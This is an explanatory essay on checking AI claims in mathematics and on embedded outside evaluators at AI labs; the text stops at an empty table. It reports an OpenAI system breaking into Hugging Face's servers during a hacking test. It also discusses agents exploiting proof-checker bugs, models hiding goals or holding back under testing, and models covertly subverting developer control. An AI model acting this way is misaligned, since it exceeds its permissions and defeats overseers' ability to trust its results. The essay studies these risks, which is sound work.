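An AI company cannot look up the answer to an unsolved problem, so open problems in mathematics avoid the main weakness of tests that a competitor writes or owns. But somebody still has to establish that a problem is unsolved, and in October 2025 OpenAI's staff mistook solved problems for unsolved ones.

### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

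The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists Paul Erdős's problems and marks each one as open or solved. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney queried GPT-5 thousands of times about the list, and Sellke reported solutions to ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution. Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, acknowledged that the model had only found solutions in the literature.

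Checking the proofs would not have caught this mistake, because the ten solutions were presumably correct and a panel of experts or Lean would have accepted them. Weil had taken "open" to mean that nobody had solved the problem, and he had taken the solutions GPT-5 found to be its own work. Catching the error required knowing the literature or emailing Bloom, who keeps the list. Weil could have accurately written that GPT-5 had found ten existing solutions that Bloom had missed. That claim would have interested mathematicians, but it would have been about the model's ability to search the literature.

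An existing solution is easiest to overlook when the problem is obscure, since few people follow the work on it. Three later claims concerned problems so well known that this mistake was very unlikely.

### Nine readers for the unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946. Place $n$ points on a plane and count the pairs that lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, spaced one unit apart, give $n-1$ such pairs, and Erdős knew of arrangements that do somewhat better. He conjectured that none does much better, so that the largest possible count, $u(n)$, satisfies

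$$u(n) \le n^{1+o(1)}$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. To refute this, one needs arrangements for ever larger $n$ whose counts exceed $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported. Their check also covered whether the result was new, which had been the problem in October, because specialists would have known if someone had already settled a famous 80-year-old question. They could not confirm from the text how the model had found the proof or how many other problems OpenAI had tried.

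Expert readers are also scarce. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog. Having nine experts read each paper would take about 6,500 readings. Three papers have already been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

### How Lean certifies a proof

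A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem and its proof, which a person or an AI system can write by any method. Lean expands the proof into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean accepts a proof only after the kernel has checked it.

Rute (2025) wrote on the Lean forum that many amateur and AI-written proofs fail before the kernel matters, because the code does not compile. But a file that compiles may still not prove its theorem. *The Math Is Haunted* (overreacted) introduces beginners to `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof. An author can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. For example, adding the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom would let an author "prove" it in one line.

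Reviewers therefore have Lean list every axiom on which the theorem depends, and a leftover `sorry` appears in that list too. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when one groups objects that are equivalent in some respect, equivalent objects become equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

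A tool called Comparator automates much of this. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, a user supplies one file with the intended theorem statement, another with the claimed proof, and a list of permitted axioms.

#### When the checker has a bug

The kernel is software, and in 2026 AI systems became good at finding its faults. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), links to two August reports on bugs that could have let a false proof through. People began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this without being asked.

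Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one command runs a proof through all of them. To pass, a false proof would have to exploit a fault in every one. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still let a false theorem through, so con-ron implements the same algorithm in a different programming language.

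Anthropic's Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its soundness under Breitner's close supervision. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, and other people wrote some of the remaining kernels, so nobody has to rely on Claude's program alone, though using it to check Claude's own proofs may look like a conflict of interest.

#### When the statement is wrong

As with the Olympiad proofs, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem. Buzzard gives an example of a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. His version is false because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

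People would soon notice that error, because nobody could prove the statement. A wrong statement that is too *easy* does more harm because it can be proved. Buzzard gives the example of a question that asks for the smallest number with some property, as problem 3 at the 2025 Olympiad did. If the formal version leaves the answer blank, a system can fill in "the smallest number with this property" and prove that it is the smallest number with this property. The system would only have to show that such a number exists. Lean would correctly accept the proof, even though the system had only restated the question.

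Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. In the same blog post, Buzzard discusses Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that sorts the building blocks of symmetry into families and 26 exceptions. To know what Axiom's system proved, a reader has to go through roughly 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups.

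The Lean code released with a paper sometimes covers a different theorem from the paper's main one. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 (13%) had code that does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code proved more, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" beside a famous conjecture will probably assume that Lean has checked the conjecture.

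### Navier–Stokes: which question OpenAI answered

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of a fluid:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the velocity, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity and $f$ an outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The problem is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity or blowup.

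OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force. A vortex in the fluid spirals inward and stretches, speeding up without limit while its total energy stays finite. OpenAI published a Lean version along with the paper, so outsiders can rerun the computer check.

The result is proved, but people disagree about how much of the problem it solves. The official description contains four statements, and a proof of any one wins the prize. Under statements A and B, the fluid's motion always stays smooth when there is no outside force, while under C and D it can break down for some smooth starting motion and some smooth force. OpenAI's system proved C and D. Because only C and D allow an outside force, they are not the exact opposites of A and B, and the proof leaves open whether the motion can break down without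 one.

Scientific American reported that many experts think of the Navier–Stokes problem as having no external force, but that the method depends on one and nobody knows whether the proof can work without it. Some mathematicians may therefore call the solution a loophole. A headline about "the Navier–Stokes problem" doesn't show whether the solution includes a force. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, was happy to call it solved. OpenAI named the statements it had proved, whereas Weil's post about the Erdős problems had given readers no way to check what had been proved.

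#### The human work behind the proof

Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone but stressed that it "does not come out of a vacuum". The solution follows a strategy close to one by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. According to Quanta, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's part was to build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, so that the combination blows up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was no longer smooth, so their result fell short of the prize. OpenAI's system completed the remaining step by keeping the combined force smooth.

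Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had related results on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Buckmaster announced them about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. The pair had a proof checked in Lean by 22 August and had planned to write a more readable account, but hurried to release their work after word reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers "can only be described as AI slop".

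In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow observes that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up in a form people can follow. Companies used to have to choose between announcing a result early and having its proof checked. With Lean, they can do both within hours, though a readable explanation may come later or not at all.

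#### What the prize-giver requires

The Clay Mathematics Institute takes much longer to recognize a solution. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, it will consider one only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The institute alone decides whether that has happened, according to its full rules (2022). No Navier–Stokes prize is therefore possible before September 2028. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

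The rules also cover credit, which checking a proof in Lean does not settle. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the clause under which the institute considers whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights. The institute may then recommend including the earlier authors in the award. theHigherGeometer imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called its own process "deliberately unhurried". The caution makes sense for a prize that also rewards understanding. Lean had already checked the proof, so the caution should not be read as doubt about it.

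### The Riemann hypothesis: certified in a day

Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part one half, apart from a known set of "trivial" zeros. The function's zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. It also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family of functions.

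By the next afternoon Lean's users had certified it. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds, which follow the questions in Buzzard's essay:

1. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
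4. Several proof checkers, some of them written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Mathlib contained the statement before anyone had a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have tailored it to suit the argument. Most new results lack this safeguard. The checkers also worked on an exported copy of the proof, where malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

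Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof separately on the university's servers. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version about 220 times shorter, which Rubinstein also checked. The figures come from his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| | Original proof | Shortened proof |
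|---|---|---|
| Released | 20 November | 25 November |
| Length | About 17 million lines | About 76,000 lines |
| Files compiled without error | 175,187 | 794 |
| Axioms used | The three standard ones | The three standard ones |
| Kernels that accepted it | Lean's own and nanoda | Six, including con-leche and con-ron |
| Rubinstein's result | 21 November | 26 November |

Rubinstein ran the first check with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Claude helped check its own proof. But he published the scripts and logs, and Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got the same result on the short version in separate runs, so a mistake by the tool would have been caught.

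Large proofs have not always been so easy for outsiders to check. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, it asked Buzzard to look at the proof. His computer ran out of memory, and he told the company that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An outside check is less independent when the company lends the equipment, though a dishonest company would be taking a large risk because universities could also compile the proof.

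The certificate covers the statement and the proof, but human understanding of the proof is still some way off. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three companies' AI systems. The Lean proof is complete, but the guide's central inequality still depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove outright. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute described the proof as "formally verified" and expected the route to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous, but it still referred to the Navier–Stokes result as "claims". The institute did not explain the difference, though the argument over the outside force may be one reason.

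### What a checked proof leaves open

A policymaker who reads that AI has solved a century-old problem probably wants to know what AI systems will be able to do next, for whom and at what price. Nobody can work that out from the proof alone. The companies have published some of the other facts needed, more than they did for the 2025 Olympiad, but outsiders have confirmed very few of them.

#### How much people contributed

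For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's staff steered the work a good deal. They launched the effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They gave some groups of AI agents the statements that would prove smoothness and others the statements that would disprove it. When about 100 agents found a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force, the staff moved agents from other problems and showed them that result. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to others. The group that succeeded had received such guidance.

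Some of this resembles the leader's help in Terence Tao's imaginary Olympiad team. "Autonomous agents" is therefore an incomplete description of how the proof came about, though the mathematics is no less impressive. In October, by contrast, OpenAI said that most of its new results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). If that is accurate, those results are stronger evidence of independent ability than the far more famous Navier–Stokes proof.

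The dispute with Buckmaster raises the possibility of an unusual form of contamination. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's products while working on closely related questions, so a model might have been trained on data from their work, even though it could not have been trained on the answer to an open problem. OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw their work before publication. It also says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their usage helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck would not tell him whether the training had involved user data.

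OpenAI's best defence is that the proofs differ considerably and that the two teams proved different results about the Euler equations. Mathematicians can check both points by comparing the papers, but they have no way to check what was in the training data.

The evidence about who did what on the Riemann hypothesis is Alpöge's own account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Neither the Lean community's certificate nor Rubinstein's checks cover the division of work.

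#### How many problems the company tried

OpenAI disclosed that it had tried all six Millennium problems still open at the time, along with a few others, and reported solving one of the six. The other five are not clear failures, because the company moved agents away from them once Navier–Stokes looked promising. Even so, disclosing these attempts is better than staying silent about failures, which distorts many milestone claims.

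The number of attempts matters even more for a large batch. If OpenAI's model had tried 1,000 problems to get 722 papers, its success rate would be about 72%, compared with under 4% if it had tried 20,000. Every proof could be correct in both cases. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing statistics on the number of problems attempted, but those statistics are self-reported, and no proof checker can confirm them.

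#### What it cost

About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem at once and had a proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, out of 300 billion across everything they tried. According to Quanta, Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, which few mathematics departments could pay.

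OpenAI estimated that the average result in its October release took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Unlike the Navier–Stokes figure, this estimate suggests that anyone with a subscription could one day prove new theorems. But it is an average per result, so it may leave out computing spent on failed attempts, and it refers to a model that subscribers could not use.

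#### Whether others can repeat it

Anyone with a large enough computer can recheck a Lean proof, but repeating the discovery is much harder. OpenAI used an internal model that was still in training and replaced it with a newer version partway through. The European Mathematical Society called the lack of access "a major problem" for open science.

Releasing the model would only partly solve this, because the proof is now public, so a rerun on the same problem would show little. A better test would be to give the released model other open problems that outsiders chose beforehand and count how many it solves.

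### What mathematicians have asked for

In June 2026 an international group published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,000 scientists signed within a week, including Tao and several other Fields Medal winners, according to VU Amsterdam's *Declaration on AI and Math* (2026). The declaration makes recommendations to AI companies, mathematicians, funders and policymakers. It was prompted partly by questions about who answers for errors in a proof from a private model, who gets the credit, and how anyone can tell whether the proof is new or an unattributed reworking of older mathematics. The mistake over the ten Erdős problems involved a similar question of novelty.

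On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but it had not yet released the proofs. The advisory group, known as AGMAI, has nine members, including the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, but they decided to set up an independent group instead. The members are unpaid, and Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing limiting their public statements, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

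AGMAI asked mathematicians how companies should release AI-generated mathematical results and received more than 600 replies. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) bases its recommendations on the norm that a paper's authors should understand the argument, have verified it themselves and take responsibility for it. It also recommends that companies stop testing advanced problems on private models altogether.

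OpenAI accepted some of the advice. Its October release included the compute estimates, the statistics on attempts, rules for correcting and citing the papers, and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. OpenAI also promised to pay for workshops on major results. Ten summaries for 722 papers is a small sample, and a company's summary is much less useful than a record of the run.

OpenAI declined the request to stop. It argued that testing internal models on mathematics helps it build better tools for scientists, and that it was working to release the model responsibly. A company does have to find out what a model can do before selling it, but that is a better reason to test in private than to announce the results while nobody else can use the model.

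Anthropic tried a different kind of disclosure in an August 2026 paper on the zeta function, which lists Claude as the author and credits it with the argument and its verification. According to the paper, Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, while Ralph Furman and Alpöge studied the result and "take responsibility for its communication". This meets part of AGMAI's norm, because named people answer for the paper, and it describes roughly what each of them did. Readers still have to take on trust how closely Sumner guided the work.

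Mathematicians are also wary of letting Lean replace the usual process. The 32 participants in an October meeting at Harvard recommended that formal proof "should supplement existing mathematical practice" and that experts in each subject guide the libraries of definitions, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). With better libraries, more results would have an agreed formal statement before the proof arrived, as the Riemann hypothesis did.

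Later that month OpenAI changed its approach again. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it described its newest manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who organise groups to make sense of them. This should help people understand the proofs, which Lean does not do. But the shepherds receive the manuscripts after the work is over, so they can explain a proof without knowing how many attempts failed before it.

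## Evaluators inside AI companies and in government

Only the companies hold the records needed to check OpenAI's statistics on how many mathematical problems its model attempted and Google DeepMind's statement that nobody helped Gemini at the Olympiad. An evaluator with access to those records could check both. Logs would show how many drafts a system discarded and what instructions engineers added. Computing records would show how much computing a result took, and a full list of runs would include unannounced failures. An evaluator inside the company can also test a model that isn't for sale, which no contest or leaderboard can do without the company's help.

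Companies began to let outside evaluators in during the autumn of 2026, for safety reasons rather than to certify scores. That summer, an OpenAI system taking a hacking test had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing (Taylor, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026). Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, published a paper that draws on the incident. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need earlier and wider access, because they had usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and the incident arose much earlier in development. Testing the final version also cannot show whether a company's monitoring covers every place where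 its staff use the model.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, "employee-like access". According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some information about safety is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals, so the company lets outsiders see it and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. They work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use its internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

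On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reported that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said its aim was to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

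A reader therefore knows what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but cannot judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This is still better than a self-reported result, because METR has less to gain from a flattering answer. But the reader has to trust METR's judgement, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR had met much less secrecy earlier in the year. Between February and March it examined the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Companies were probably more open because a list of misbehaving agents is less valuable to a rival than a method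 for speeding up research. They may well also want to keep secret how many attempts a famous proof took and how much computing power it used.

Inside access has already led to a published disagreement. METR also reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report, using a private version of the report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

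### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI too. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares two of these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
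|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, stages of training, data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts |
| Subject | Risks, including from automated research | Whether models could subvert their developers' control unnoticed | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
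| Limits on publishing | Redactions but no veto | Redactions; staff remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | Redactions; nothing about internal-only models |

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let METR set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside a model as it trains, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Goodfire's arrangement looks to Mowshowitz a lot like contract work.

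OpenAI has a large say in the choice of questions, because it agrees the scope with each assessor and controls further access. Transluce may ask to see more during its six weeks, but OpenAI can always refuse. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the unredacted report. OpenAI therefore has some reason to grant requests.

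Critics focused on the assessors' access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal chat. If an employee who isn't an approved contact approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

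The critics are right about the promise, as Transluce itself wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is therefore the only one in the table that clearly makes staff embedded evaluators in the full sense. Mowshowitz largely agrees but still welcomes the pilots, because OpenAI chose credible partners and nobody had forced it to.

Two of the publishing rules would seriously hinder checks on a milestone claim. Suppose OpenAI announces that an internal model has proved another famous theorem while Transluce is working inside the company. Transluce might have tested that model, but it could not publish anything about the results. Or suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that forty failed runs came before the successful one. Apollo could not repeat this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or the team established it independently. If OpenAI declined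 to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal. The rule helps prevent errors, since engineers can be wrong about their colleagues' work, but it also gives the company some control over the most useful kind of evidence, which an outsider would not have known to look for.

OpenAI's protocols also include "responsible disclosure periods", which can delay publication. Delaying a report of a security flaw gives the company time to fix it, but if the correction to a headline score were delayed by even a few weeks, most people would have stopped paying attention by the time it came out.

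### Who pays the evaluators

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and workspace. Anthropic does pay a second evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this sort of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

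More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published their own conditions that day. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) allows the company under evaluation to pay the evaluator, as long as payment doesn't depend on the findings. The evaluator also should not belong to an AI company or have "other significant commercial business" with it. This second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a large consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI will often want to work with the company it evaluates, and even a small specialist can become an acquisition target. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

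The forum also has a longer standard for independence, called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard is full of loopholes. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A few more questions on a disclosure form could close those gaps, but no form would address Bak-Coleman's other complaint, that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026), published by the law and policy site Just Security, raises similar doubts about whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

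Using several evaluators at once would help a little, because a company that dropped one for a harsh report would have to explain why it kept the others. Paying evaluators from a common pool would end their financial dependence on the company, but they would still depend on it for access as long as it chooses its evaluators.

### What access has to produce

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that outside evaluators' access leads to useful results. Suppose a company claims that its model reached a milestone without human help, and shows an evaluator fifty logs that contain none. Access to those logs supports the claim only if there were no other runs. So the evaluator also needs an independent way to count the runs, such as computing records, and must choose which logs to read.

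Take OpenAI's statement that most of its October results in mathematics came from one prompt to one agent. It published 722 papers and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. If people had secretly guided 5% of the papers, a random sample of ten would miss all of them about 60% of the time. With a random sample of 60, the chance is only

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.05$$

or 5%. Reading 60 run records is a few weeks' work for a small team, and an evaluator with access to the logs could do it without publishing any of them.

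Apollo Research recommends something similar, although it was writing about safety and not replying to Brookings. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, similarly said when METR moved into Anthropic that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

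Some claims resist any amount of ordinary testing. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, distinguish between showing that an ability is present and showing that a hidden property is absent. A model that proves a hard theorem can prove hard theorems. But a model that hides a secret goal during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none. By Bayes' rule,

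$$\frac{P(\text{hidden goal} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{no hidden goal} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{hidden goal})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no hidden goal})} \times \frac{P(\text{hidden goal})}{P(\text{no hidden goal})}$$

and if both kinds of model always pass, the first fraction on the right is 1. The test has then told the evaluator nothing, however many times the model passes.

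Evidence from inside the model can work better. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple detectors trained on a model's internal signals caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Independent evaluators do not usually get the internal access these detectors need, and Seth and Sankarapu do not think such methods are mature enough to settle the question alone.

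This mostly favors milestone claims, because they assert that an ability is present. For the same reason, a low score doesn't prove that a model is safe. The model might hold back, or a better test setup might bring out more ability, as happened with Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3.

### METR's time horizons

METR also produces a headline figure of its own. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR times people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. One can write the curve as

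$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls.

In March 2025 METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about one hour, a figure that is now far out of date. This means the model had an even chance of completing a task that took a skilled person an hour. It doesn't measure how long the model took or how long it could work without supervision. With $\beta = 1$, chosen here to keep the sums simple, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. For someone who needs an 80% success rate, its horizon would therefore be 15 minutes.

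The estimate becomes less certain as models improve, because long tasks are expensive to create and time. Suppose METR had only ten tasks that take a person eight hours, and a model solved five of them. The best estimate of its horizon would be eight hours. But a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 19% to 81%, which on the same curve means a horizon anywhere from under two hours to nearly 35. Results on shorter tasks narrow the range somewhat, but they add little when the model solves nearly all of them.

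METR chooses the tasks, runs the tests and publishes the results for its time-horizon estimates, so they avoid the usual weakness of a self-reported score. METR also cites these estimates when it reviews companies, as in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic report from February 2026. For that review, METR also used five passages missing from the report's public version and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. A time horizon is a decent summary of progress on one kind of work, but METR evidently doesn't think it can replace information from inside the company.

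### Government testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that their tests have found safety problems that the developers then fixed. A government institute doesn't depend on an AI company for its budget, so one of the worries about Accenture doesn't apply. But it may still depend on companies for access. Seth and Sankarapu describe the British institute's pre-release access as voluntary.

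Jake Taylor, who helped set up the American effort in 2023, thinks its design was wrong. More than 200 organisations joined its consortium, and that part worked. But the testers needed to be inside the AI companies, and they had "neither the funding nor the access". Taylor compares the result to a chip factory that tests only finished wafers. Those tests can show that a wafer has failed, but not which step ruined it. He writes that this gap remains.

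CAISI's work also has limited value for settling public claims if the public can't see it. A 2026 executive order set up a classified test of hacking ability, which determines whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Secrecy is sensible there, but the public can't use a classified score to check a company's press release. Taylor wants CAISI to publish a second, open set of evaluations that would show what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured.

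CAISI could publish its procedures, settings and scores, and keep its current questions secret until it retires them. The usual objection to publishing is that adversaries could learn from a published test what to evade. Taylor answers that cryptographers settled this long ago: the algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and people trust them because the government chose them in the open. The comparison works for methods but not for questions, because a good cipher stays strong after everyone has read it, while a test of ability loses much of its value once a model has trained on the answers.

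Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an alternative, an industry-funded body that would test models that companies volunteer up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". Taylor also has a stake, since he now runs an AI company, Axiomatic AI, but his objection is fair. If companies choose what to submit, the body would never see the internal models behind the most striking claims.

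### Four levels of assurance

Companies can describe either a brief outside test or a deep investigation as an independent evaluation, so readers need a way to tell them apart. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading companies, based on how much an auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
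|---|---|---|
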